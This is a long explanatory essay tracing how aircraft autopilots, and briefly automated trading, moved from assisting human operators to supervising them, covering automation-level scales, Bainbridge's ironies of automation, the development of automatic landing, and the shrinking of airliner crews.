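# From Assisting Operators to Replacing Them: The Histories of the Aircraft Autopilot and Automated Trading

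## What it means for a machine to take over from its operator

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or follow a flight path that the crew or a computer has chosen. In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares and other securities by sending orders to an exchange, where another computer matches buyers with sellers. Engineers built the first autopilots in the 1910s to spare pilots the work of holding an aircraft steady. From around 1970, exchanges and brokers introduced computers to transmit orders and prices, but people still made the trades.

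Autopilots and automated trading systems both came to do much of their operators' work. In much of today's share trading, no person decides on individual orders. Airliners, however, still fly with two pilots, even though the autopilot does most of the steering and can land the aircraft at a suitably equipped airport.

Pilots and traders are both operators in the engineer's sense of people who run a technical system and are responsible for what it does. A flight and a trade each involve several jobs, so whether a machine has taken over from the operator depends on which job one means.

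| | Job | What it involves | Who did it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Stabilising | Keeping the wings level and the nose at the right angle, with constant small corrections | Pilot |
| | Navigating | Working out where the aircraft is and which heading and height will keep it on its route | Navigator or pilot |
| | Managing systems | Running the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Flight engineer or pilot |
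| | Deciding | Choosing to divert, to wait, to go round a storm or to abandon an approach | Captain |
| | Landing | Bringing the aircraft down onto the runway, with little time to correct a mistake | Pilot |
| Trade | Deciding | Choosing what to buy or sell, how much, and at what price | Investor or trader |
| | Routing | Choosing where and when to send the order, and in what pieces | Broker |
| | Quoting a price | Standing ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one | Dealer |
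| | Matching | Pairing an order to buy with an order to sell | Dealers and brokers on the exchange floor |
| | Checking | Making sure the order is what the customer meant and that the firm can afford it | Clerks and supervisors |

Someone who buys ten shares on a phone decides what to buy and leaves the rest to computers. An airliner crew in cruise may likewise keep making the decisions while the autopilot stabilises and navigates the aircraft. An important difference is that a trade can stop between any two of its steps, usually leaving someone with more or fewer shares than they wanted, whereas an aircraft in flight must always be stabilised, whatever happens to the other tasks.

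### Levels of automation

The usual way to describe how a person and a machine divide a job is a ten-step scale, and it comes from neither aviation nor finance. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and robots that could do such work alone did not exist. What engineers could build lay somewhere in between, and the scale was a way of laying out the choices. The original table ran to three pages. Later writers mostly reprint a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

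| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help and the person does everything |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
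| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its own program determines whether it informs the person |
| 10 | The computer selects and carries out every action and takes no account of the person |

The big step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, nothing happens if the person does nothing, but from level 6 upward the machine acts unless somebody stops it, even if the person has fallen asleep.

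Designers seldom use all ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software in which a person and a computer explore data together, found only five of them. The most automated systems it covered were at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the user.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the scale mostly covers choosing and acting, though machines also help people see and understand. They split any job into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and proposed that a designer can automate each to a different degree. A weather radar, for instance, acquires much of the information but leaves the crew to choose a way round the storm.

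An autopilot that only holds a heading is the first of two simple examples. The pilot turns a knob to 090 degrees, due east. The autopilot reads the actual heading, say 084, subtracts it from the chosen one, and banks the aircraft to the right until the difference is gone. A basic design might command one degree of bank for each degree of error, up to a limit of 25. A six-degree error then produces a gentle six-degree bank, which shrinks as the aircraft nears the chosen heading.

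The other is an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and decides when and where to send them. Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares by the end of the day. Sending the order all at once would push the price up, so the fund's trader gives it to the program. The simplest version divides New York's 390-minute trading day into 78 five-minute slices and buys about 1,282 shares in each. A better version buys faster when the market is busy.

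| Function | Heading-hold autopilot | Order-splitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the heading from a compass or gyroscope | Reads prices and trading volumes from the exchange |
| Analysing it | Subtracts the actual heading from the chosen one | Compares the shares bought so far with the schedule |
| Deciding | Sets the angle of bank, towards a heading that the pilot chose | Sets the size, time and destination of each small order, within a total and a deadline that the trader chose |
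| Acting | Moves the control surfaces | Sends the orders |

On the ten-level scale, both machines sit at about level 7 for the narrow job, because they act without asking and an instrument or screen then shows the result. The trading system is at level 8 if the trader has to open a window to see the orders. For choosing the heading or the share, both machines sit at level 1. Calling an aircraft or a trading desk "highly automated" therefore means very little unless one specifies the job.

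The scale also doesn't account for a machine's speed or what happens when someone switches it off. A program that sends one order every five minutes can have the same level as one that sends hundreds a second, but a trader can follow only the slower one. Switching off the order-splitter leaves the fund with fewer shares than it wanted, while switching off the autopilot means a pilot has to fly the aircraft at once.

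Specialists have a more basic doubt about whether the level of automation predicts how operators will behave. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that existing models may fail to describe operators in complex real systems, and that research should move away from artificial laboratory situations. That is a good reason to use the scale to describe who does what, but not to predict how operators will behave.

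### The operator as supervisor

Somewhere in the upper half of the scale, the operator's work becomes what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it, and steps in when needed.

A manipulator that T. L. Brooks developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s is an early example of a machine taking over from its operator. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut and entered commands to grasp it, turn it 180 degrees, pull, and go back and turn again if the pull met resistance. After that, the arm removed nuts at the press of a button. The operator could stop it at any moment or take over by moving the control stick. But by then the stick and the arm were in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before the operator could steer. Pilots and traders face less mechanical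 versions of the same problem.

Supervisory jobs were spreading well before computers had most of their current abilities. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a class of work that had grown over the previous 15 years, in which operators had very high responsibility but very little to do.

Supervision also helps to sort out the phrase "full automation", which people use for at least three different things.

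A machine may carry out one task from start to finish, such as landing an aircraft or matching orders on an exchange, while people handle the rest of the operation.

A machine may instead carry out a whole operation while people watch. Some trading firms work this way, but no passenger airline does. The firms' programs choose the trades, send the orders and manage the resulting holdings all day, and the staff have a kill switch that cancels the firm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones.

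A machine may also carry out a whole operation with nobody able to step in, either because no competent person is present or because the operation is over before a person could react. One example is a light aircraft that lands itself after its only pilot has passed out. In practice, another is a trading program that can do damage in less time than it takes to read a warning. A firm can end up in this position without choosing it, simply by making its programs so fast that the supervisor, though still at the desk with the switch, can no longer use it in time.

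### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what happens to the person who supervises the machine. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. By irony she meant an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected.

Bainbridge starts with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate, leaving the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that were too hard to specify. Often nobody has thought about how to support him in doing them. Designers also make mistakes that cause trouble in the plant, though Bainbridge conceded that good figures on this were hard to come by. The low opinion of operators is open to dispute. *The ironies of human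 factors* (2025) uses her paper to argue that the variability in human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a liability, is what makes many of their own solutions work.

Two tasks in particular stay with the operator: watching the machine, and taking over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from a machine needs manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies of people moving a process from one setting to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the process moved smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshot and corrected, so the process oscillated around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner again. He also usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual.

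The people who supervise an automated process also need to know how it behaves. They learn this by acting on the process and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching does not replace, and they recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

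A person in control also keeps a mental picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build this picture. An operator who must take over in seconds has to act without it.

Bainbridge thought watching was the worse task, although it sounds easier. Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, until the fault is too big to correct. The more basic problem is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator does. If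 it makes decisions faster than he can and weighs more factors, he cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. The vigilance finding came from experiments, but the loss of manual skill was partly an inference. The studies compared experts with novices, and Bainbridge argued that an expert out of practice would come to resemble a novice. She also reported evidence that automation helps. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot had freed them to think. The case against automation is therefore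 narrower than her title might suggest, since it concerns operators whom a company keeps as backups without giving them regular practice.

In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted almost thirty years after the original argument.

### What the argument predicts

If Bainbridge was right, several things should show up in the history of cockpits and trading desks.

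Operators who rarely do a job by hand will probably get worse at it, and a generation that never did it by hand will probably be less skilled than the one before. Trouble is most likely just after a machine hands back control, when the operator knows least about what is going on. The research on pilots' flying skills is relevant to both predictions, as is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

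We would also expect supervisors to miss failures in machines that have long worked well, and to miss more of them as the machines get faster. One test of this prediction is the case of Knight Capital, a brokerage whose faulty program traded for about 45 minutes in 2012 before staff stopped it.

Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training, because operators no longer get practice from their daily work. Cutting training because the machines have become reliable runs against her argument. She suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

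The predictions differ for the two industries because they have different options when a machine fails. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised doing it automatically, which makes the operator's faded skill matter much less. An exchange can often halt trading, although this is expensive for people who need to sell during the halt. An aircraft in the air was her own example of a process that a person or machine must stabilise. She thought no operator could help with failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning. These required a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. One would therefore expect lost skill to cause more of the harm in aviation, and failed monitoring to cause more of it in markets.

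Bainbridge's argument would be undermined if operators with little manual practice regularly took over well, or if supervisors caught fast failures in time. The survival of the two-pilot crew is weaker evidence against it. She expected people to remain in automated systems partly for reasons other than efficiency, including that the public would not accept a high-risk system with no human in it. An airline could keep its pilots for that reason alone, even if they were no longer good at taking over.

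## The autopilot from Sperry's gyroscope to automatic landing, 1912 to the 1970s

Stabilising the aircraft was the first of the pilot's jobs to pass to a machine. Lawrence Sperry, a young American flier, built the machine between 1912 and 1914. His father Elmer ran a Brooklyn company that made gyroscopic compasses for ships, and the US Navy paid for the research.

### How the stabiliser worked

A gyroscope is a heavy wheel spinning in a frame of pivots. While it spins, its axle keeps pointing the same way, no matter how the frame turns around it. If an aircraft rolls five degrees to the left, the angle between the axle and the aircraft changes by five degrees. The autopilot measures that change to determine how far the aircraft has tipped.

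Elmer Sperry used a pendulum to find the vertical in his stabiliser for ships, but this method fails in an aircraft. Invention & Technology's *Flying Blind* explains that in a banked turn the pendulum swings towards the cabin floor, indicating that the wings are level when they may be steeply tilted.

Sperry's device had four gyroscopes turning at 7,000 revolutions a minute, according to HistoryNet. When the aircraft moved relative to one of them, a linkage opened a valve, and compressed air drove a piston that moved the control surfaces. If the left wing dropped, the pistons moved the ailerons, the hinged panels at the back of the wings, to lift it again. As the wing rose, its angle to the gyroscope shrank, and the ailerons returned to neutral. Engineers call this feedback, because the machine's output changes the measurement that drives it. A similar loop worked the elevators on the tail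 to keep the nose level. A vane that measured airspeed could also trigger a correction if the aircraft was about to stall. The device weighed 40 pounds.

The Navy sent Lieutenant Patrick Bellinger to fly with Sperry during the tests. Bellinger had trouble supervising the autopilot and tended to grab the controls whenever the gyroscopes seemed slow to respond. On one flight he resisted the urge for too long, and the aircraft flew into the sea. Both men were soaked but not seriously hurt.

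### The demonstration of 18 June 1914

Sperry entered the stabiliser in an aeroplane safety competition at Bezons, on the Seine near Paris. On his first pass he flew by the judges with both arms in the air. On the next, his mechanic, Emil Cachin, climbed about seven feet out along the wing. The aircraft tipped under his weight, and the stabiliser levelled it. On the last pass both men stood on the wings and waved, leaving the pilot's seat empty. Sperry won first prize, 50,000 francs.

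The flights showed only that a machine could keep an aircraft level for a few minutes on a sunny day, even when somebody upset its balance. William Cathcart, a leading aviation writer, went much further, declaring that the human factor could now be "entirely eliminated and replaced by an unerring apparatus". HistoryNet also reports that Sperry gave a French officer a ride with an unassisted take-off and landing, but this is hard to believe because nothing in the device as described measured height.

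The French tested the stabiliser during the First World War and found that it was too heavy and interfered with the violent manoeuvres that could save a pilot in combat. Because it was designed to hold an aircraft level, it resisted any sudden steep turn, whether caused by a gust or by the pilot. Level flight suited a flying bomb better, and Sperry worked on one for the US military. HistoryNet attributes the bomb's poor results largely to unreliable engines.

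### Long flights and flying blind

For most of the 1920s, gyroscopes in aircraft informed pilots rather than replacing them. In cloud, a pilot cannot feel the difference between a banked turn and level flight, because in both he feels pressed straight down into his seat. If he doesn't correct the aircraft, it starts to turn, drops its nose and gains speed. He notices the speed and pulls back on the stick to climb, which tightens the turn until the aircraft crashes or breaks up. A gyroscopic instrument shows him the turn, but he has to trust it over what he feels. In September 1929 the test pilot James Doolittle took off, flew a course and landed under a hood, using only instruments and radio.

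Blind flying added to the pilot's work, because he had to watch the instruments, listen to radio beams, read a map and keep the aircraft level, often at the end of a tiring flight. The stabiliser now had a use, since it could keep the aircraft level while he did the rest. Time reported that a revived version had flown a three-engined Ford for nearly 60 trial hours, and judged it quicker and more accurate than "a sleepy pilot".

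However, friction in the pivots made the gyroscopes drift, which would slowly tilt the aircraft. Drift produced a turn without the proper bank, which a pendulum can detect, so the Sperry company went back to using pendulums to keep realigning the autopilot's gyroscopes.

In 1933 Wiley Post had a prototype autopilot installed in his Lockheed Vega and flew round the world alone in under eight days, navigating and occasionally dozing while it flew the plane. Airliners began to carry the autopilot in 1934. According to Invention & Technology, it could not yet hold a course for hours, but it could give a pilot a break of ten or fifteen minutes.

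Bombers had a further use for the autopilot in the Second World War. In American aircraft, the Norden bombsight could steer through the autopilot on the run to the target, so the bombardier's aiming directly controlled the flight path. The heavy, steady machine had been a nuisance in dogfights, but it suited bomb runs well.

### Across the Atlantic in 1947

On 21 September 1947 an American military transport, a four-engined Douglas C-54 Skymaster, flew about 2,400 miles from Stephenville in Newfoundland to Brize Norton in England. Some later accounts call it a C-53, a smaller twin-engined type, but *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948) and newspapers of the time give C-54. According to the 1948 article, the aircraft took off automatically, and neither pilot nor navigator interfered with the equipment for the whole 12 hours and 5 minutes. The New Zealand Press Association put the flight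 at 10 hours 15 minutes, but the longer figure is better supported because an Air Force magazine also gave it.

The controller, which reporters called a mechanical brain, worked through a sequence that people had set before departure. This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* reprints the magazine's description. The controller raised the wheels at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000 feet, and set the power for the climb. It then held a chosen compass heading until a counter reached a chosen number of miles. Near the destination, it homed on a radio station. When it reached the station, it lowered the wheels and flaps, circled down to 2,000 feet and followed a radio beam to the runway. On the Atlantic flight, a lorry at Brize Norton and two ships supplied the radio signals.

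Time's *Science* reported that 14 people got out of the aircraft, which newspapers called pilotless. Press' *Aircraft Flies Atlantic Without a Pilot* (1947) mentioned an emergency crew of nine, which matches Time's figure if the five observers named by This Day in Aviation are added. The crew taxied the aircraft into position, somebody pressed a button, and from then on they watched. Their commander said that they could have slept but were too interested in the equipment.

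The C-54 flew fully automatically from take-off to landing, 18 years before an airliner touched down automatically with passengers. A military expert predicted crewless airliners that would change the economics of flying. But the controller could only follow a preset sequence, so someone on board would have had to deal with a closed airfield or a failing engine. Captain Thomas Wells, who flew in the aircraft, also admitted that some of the landings had been hard, and said the team had picked the C-54 because its undercarriage could withstand them.

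### The last 200 feet

Britain had a particular reason to want a better way to land in fog, because its wartime bombers had sometimes returned to find every airfield within reach covered by it. In 1945 and 1946 the government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a branch of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, to work on the problem for military and civil aircraft.

The US Army had already made an automatic landing in 1937, as Air & Space's *The First Autolanding* recounts, and a Boeing 247 had landed automatically in Britain early in 1945, reportedly in complete darkness. The Boeing could follow the beam until it met the ground because it flew slowly and approached at a shallow angle. But a large airliner has to flare, raising its nose in the last few seconds so that it sinks more slowly.

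Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained the unit's reasoning. A skilful pilot could follow radio beams down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of the touchdown point, but then had to see the ground. One beam marked the line of the runway and another the slope of descent, an arrangement that became the instrument landing system (ILS). Reflections from buildings bent the beams, and the errors were too large near the ground. Taylor thought it a logical step to have a machine combine the readings from gyroscopes and radio signals, since that was all the pilot was doing in fog.

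Existing autopilots were not accurate enough for landing. They had been built for cruising, and at low speed the control surfaces are less effective and must move further to make the same correction. Even after the unit modified a newer model, its aircraft ended up an average of 21 yards from the centreline over 100 approaches, which is only 4 yards from the edge of a runway 50 yards wide.

The unit responded by changing the guidance for the end of the approach. *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959) describes a system that used ILS until it needed more accurate guidance, then switched to a leader cable and a radio altimeter. The cable ran along the ground and carried a current, and the aircraft sensed its magnetic field to find the centreline. The altimeter bounced radio waves off the ground and could resolve differences in height of two feet.

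The altimeter also controlled the flare. Taylor's rule was

h + k × (dh/dt) = 0

where h is the height, dh/dt is the rate at which the height changes, and k is a time in seconds. Rearranged, it makes the rate of descent equal to h divided by k, so the aircraft sinks more and more slowly as it gets lower. The unit found that a k of about 4.5 seconds worked best, three times the value in landings by hand. At 54 feet the rule asks for a descent of 12 feet per second, which is a normal approach. At 27 feet it asks for 6, and at 9 feet it asks for 2, which Taylor considered safe for touchdown.

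The rule as stated would never land the aircraft, because the descent rate falls to zero along with the height. One solution is to measure h from an imaginary level nine feet below the runway, so that the wheels touch down at 2 feet per second. The flare then begins 45 feet above the runway and lasts about eight seconds.

In *The development of Automatic Landing*, Easson (2011), who did much of the unit's experimental flying in the late 1950s, dates the first demonstration of the entire system to 3 July 1950. The work then lost priority until 1954, when the Royal Air Force asked for automatic landing on its nuclear bombers. *The night London Airport was mine*, a memoir by one of the unit's test pilots, explains that the bombers would have to scatter to other airfields before an attack, whatever the weather.

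By October 1958 the Blind Landing Experimental Unit had made over 2,000 fully automatic landings. Its *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), a brief for newsreel companies, describes one. The pilot positioned the aircraft, set the runway heading, and engaged the autopilot to follow the two beams. Once the descent was steady, he selected automatic landing. At about 300 feet a switch engaged the landing equipment, which then ran through its stages automatically. The throttles began to close at about 50 feet. At about 20 feet the autopilot swung the nose into line with the runway to cancel the sideways drift from a crosswind. After selecting automatic landing, the pilot only monitored it until the wheels touched, when he disengaged the system and steered.

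American officials had preferred to give the pilot better instruments and leave him in control. In 1961 they sent a Douglas DC-7 to Bedford, where the unit was by then based, to have the British system installed. According to Easson, the tests won them over to automatic landing. Few airports would have laid a leader cable, but improved ILS aerials soon made it unnecessary.

### One accident in ten million

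Charnley reported that the system already landed much better than pilots did by hand in good visibility. The remaining problem for airlines was reliability, because the trials had used a single channel, with one set of sensors, computer and motors and nothing to take over if it failed.

Britain's Air Registration Board, which certified aircraft, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million. St John, the unit's superintendent, acknowledged in *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969) that nobody had yet reached that level.

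A single channel could not meet the target, as an example with invented but plausible figures shows. Suppose a channel fails once in every 1,000 hours, and a failure is fatal if it happens in the last 36 seconds of a landing, a hundredth of an hour. The chance of a fatal failure on any one landing is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times worse than the target.

Adding a second channel makes it possible to detect a fault by comparing the two, but not to identify which channel has it. If one calls for nose up and the other for nose down, the safe response is to disconnect both. Engineers called this "fail soft" and now usually call it "fail-passive". The autopilot stops without throwing the aircraft off its path, and the pilot lands. In thick fog at 30 feet, however, the pilot may not be able to see enough to land.

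With three channels, the two that agree can outvote the one that doesn't and the landing continues, which makes the system fail-operational. It loses its majority only if two channels fail during the same 36 seconds. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × (1/100,000)², or about one in 3.3 billion. On paper, that is more than 300 times better than the target.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the channels fail independently. Suppose one fault in a hundred affects all three at once, perhaps because they share a power supply. The chance of such a fault during the landing is 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one in ten million, which alone uses up the whole allowance. Keeping the channels separate therefore mattered as much as the number of channels. The Hawker Siddeley Trident, the short-haul jet that British European Airways (BEA) had ordered with fog in mind, eventually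 had three channels with no common elements.

Vickers and Elliott Brothers chose a different arrangement for the long-haul VC10. Lumsden explains in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that each of the aircraft's two autopilots had its own monitor, so the system could detect which one was faulty and switch to the other. The designers expected this to be lighter and cheaper than three channels, but the difference turned out to be small. The two autopilots were also often slightly out of step, and the jolt of switching between them could make the second disconnect as well.

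Both aircraft suffered from nuisance disconnects, in which the monitoring shut off equipment that was working well enough. These were frequent because the extra channels added to guard against rare failures created more chances for disagreement. Engineers cured the problem on the Trident by building a little slack into the switches that compared the channels. They never got the disconnect rate on the VC10 low enough for landing in dense fog. British Airways decided in 1973 to give up automatic landing on the VC10, which seldom met fog on its routes to Africa and Asia anyway.

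Nobody could have proved from experience alone that the system met the target. The Trident had made more than 50,000 automatic landings by 1980. Even if none had failed, that record would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk was below about one in 17,000 per landing. The safety case therefore had to rest on calculated failure rates and the assumption that the channels were independent.

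### The Trident and the visibility categories

The first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers came on 10 June 1965, when a BEA Trident from Paris Le Bourget landed at Heathrow. London Air Travel's *BA100* (2019) calls it the world's first fully automatic landing of a commercial passenger aircraft. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a notice in an engineering journal, describes it more narrowly as an "Autoflare" landing with 80 passengers, using a two-channel system that the Air Registration Board had approved a week earlier. The weather was fair, as *The first autoland in commercial service?* points out. Two channels were therefore enough, because the pilots could see the runway if the channels disconnected.

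Landing in fog took longer, and the authorities approved it in stages. In 1965 the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted a set of visibility categories based on British work. Each category has two limits, a decision height and a runway visual range. The decision height is the height at which the pilots must climb away unless they can see enough to land. The runway visual range is how far along the runway they can see its lights or markings. The limits have changed since 1965, and the figures below are more recent ones.

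| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | At least 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | At least 300 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | At least 175 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 to 175 metres |
| IIIC | None | No minimum |

In Category I the pilots usually land by eye. In Category III they may see a few lights just before touchdown, or nothing, and the autopilot normally has to land the aircraft. Airlines do not use Category IIIC, partly because pilots who had landed in zero visibility could not see to taxi off the runway.

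According to Easson, the Trident received approval for Category II in 1968, IIIA in 1972 and IIIB in 1975. The FAST Museum dates the Trident's first "blind" landing in scheduled passenger service to November 1966, which is hard to reconcile with those approvals. The French airline Air Inter may have a better documented claim. *Trident Autoland* reports that one of its Caravelles made the first passenger landing in actual Category IIIA conditions on 9 January 1969, two months after the French authorities had approved it.

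### Why the pilots stayed

Pilots commonly and informally estimate that about one in a hundred airline landings today is automatic. Most landings take place in weather clear enough for the pilot to see the runway. An automatic landing also needs a suitable ILS signal, which aircraft taking off ahead can disturb. In fog, controllers leave bigger gaps between aircraft to protect the signal, so an airport handles fewer of them. Wind also limits automatic landings. The VC10's system was cleared for winds of up to 25 knots, which covered more than 98 per cent of winds at Heathrow, and pilots had to land the aircraft themselves in stronger winds.

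Majendie (1963), in *Automatic Landing*, predicted that automatic landing would change neither the number of crew nor the basic responsibilities of an airline pilot. He had reason to be reassuring, because he worked for Smiths, which made the Trident's autopilot and needed pilots to accept it. On this point he was right. When airlines later cut their crews, they removed people other than the two pilots.

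One reason is that the airlines bought automatic landing to keep to their timetables. Diversions and the preparations for them were expensive. St John estimated that Concorde's payload would be about 6 per cent of its total weight, while its reserve fuel for diversions would probably exceed 10 per cent. A landing system reliable enough to reduce that reserve could earn an airline far more than one pilot's salary.

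The machine also depended on the crew to choose the airfield, set up the approach, check that the channels were working and climb away if another aircraft was blocking the runway. The target of one in ten million covered only the landing manoeuvre, not emergencies elsewhere in the flight, such as an engine fire over the sea. Systems that can choose an airport and land there after a pilot has collapsed came decades later, on small aircraft.

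Airline pilots still made most landings by hand, so they kept practising the hardest routine part of a flight. They got far less practice at flying by hand in the cruise, where the autopilot flew the aircraft nearly all the time.

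## The airliner crew: from five people to two, and the stalled move to one

Around 1950, an airliner crossing the Atlantic often had five people in its cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Over the next four decades, airlines reduced the crew to the two pilots.

| Crew member | Work | What took it over | When most airlines dropped the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanging position and weather reports with the ground, often in Morse code | Long-range voice radio that the pilots could use themselves | Late 1940s and 1950s |
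| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position over oceans from the stars and radio signals | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Running the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | Jet engines, automatic system controls and electronic warning displays | From the 1980s, as new aircraft types replaced old ones |

Inertial navigation needs no signal from outside the aircraft. Gyroscopes keep a small platform level, and accelerometers on it measure every change in speed. A computer adds up those changes to get the speed, then adds up the speed over time to get the distance. An aircraft that accelerates from rest at one metre per second squared for 100 seconds reaches 100 metres per second and covers five kilometres. Small errors also add up, and early airline systems typically drifted about a mile in each hour of flight. The Boeing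 747, which entered service in 1970, carried three inertial systems so that its pilots could compare the readings.

The flight engineer lasted longest, partly because American regulations from 1948 required one on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. The rule did not distinguish between large piston engines, which needed constant attention, and jets, which needed much less. In the mid-1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced it with a test of whether the proposed crew could handle the work. The Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 both passed with two pilots.

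### The dispute over the third seat

In the late 1950s, the unions fought over who should fill the third seat. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, demanded a qualified pilot, while the flight engineers' union defended its members' jobs. Some airlines settled by carrying three pilots and an engineer on their first jets. After a strike in 1961, a presidential commission recommended returning to a crew of three. United Airlines later flew the 737 with a third pilot for more than a decade, although the aircraft's certificate required only two.

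Each extra cockpit position cost an airline around five salaries per aircraft, because an airliner in daily service needs perhaps five crews to cover days off, leave and training.

The argument reached a crisis in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots. Boeing was also developing the 757 and 767, which would replace many aircraft flown by crews of three. ALPA threatened a nationwide stoppage. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings.

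ALPA argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft near busy airports and would be badly needed in an emergency. The airlines and manufacturers pointed to about 15 years of two-pilot jet flying, and said that an engineer would have little to do on the new aircraft. The task force held hearings, examined accident and incident records, and found no sign that jets with three-person crews were safer. The comparison was rough, since the aircraft differed in many ways besides crew size. But the two-pilot jets mostly flew short routes, so they made more take-offs and landings per hour, which should have made their record look worse, if anything.

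In July 1981 the task force concluded that the FAA had been right to certify the DC-9-80 for two pilots and that safety did not justify adding a third person. It also thought two pilots could safely fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310. Boeing had already built some 767s with a flight engineer's station, and it converted about 30 of them for two pilots before delivery. When the two-pilot 747-400 entered service in 1989, even the largest airliners no longer needed an engineer.

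### Flying by keyboard

Two pilots could do the work of three partly because their work had changed. The 767 of 1982 was among the first airliners with a full flight management system, a cockpit computer that stores the route and guides the autopilot along it. Before departure, the crew enter the route, the aircraft's weight, the expected winds and a "cost index", which compares the airline's cost of time with its cost of fuel. The computer flies the aircraft faster when the index is higher.

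The computer also plans the descent. Pilots traditionally allowed three miles for every 1,000 feet, so an aircraft at 35,000 feet would start down about 105 miles out. The flight management system calculates the starting point more exactly from the aircraft's weight, the wind and any height restrictions along the route. If the crew have set a lower altitude, it begins the descent there.

Electronic screens replaced most of the dials. One shows the aircraft's position on a moving map, so the pilots no longer have to work it out from separate instruments. Others show the state of the engines and systems and display a message when something goes wrong, often with the steps for dealing with it. Boeing counted 365 lights, gauges and switches in the 747-400's cockpit, down from 971 in earlier 747s.

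In cruise, the crew's job had become supervisory control. They programmed the flight, watched the computer carry it out, and changed the program when air traffic controllers changed the plan.

### Surprises and mistaken modes

Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, surveyed about 200 volunteers who flew the Boeing 757 at two American airlines for a NASA report published in 1989, and sent them a second questionnaire a year after the first. Most liked the aircraft, but just over half agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and roughly a fifth said there were modes or features they did not understand. They also disagreed about whether the automation reduced their workload. Wiener called some of it "clumsy automation" because it saved work during the cruise, when pilots had little to do, and added work near the airport, when they were busiest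 and a late change of runway could require a burst of typing.

In an experiment published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, tested how well pilots understood their aircraft's automation. Twenty experienced Boeing 737-300 pilots flew a simulated trip while the researchers set them tasks and asked what the automation would do next. The pilots handled routine flying well, but many had gaps in their knowledge that showed only in unusual situations. One task was to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still commanding take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting it, it will push them forward again. Most of the pilots did not disconnect it.

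A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods argued that these errors become more likely as designers add modes, especially when the system can change mode without a pilot's command, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. The pilots then have to track changes they did not make. A questionnaire and a 20-person experiment cannot show how often this leads to accidents, and the new aircraft crashed less often than the ones they replaced.

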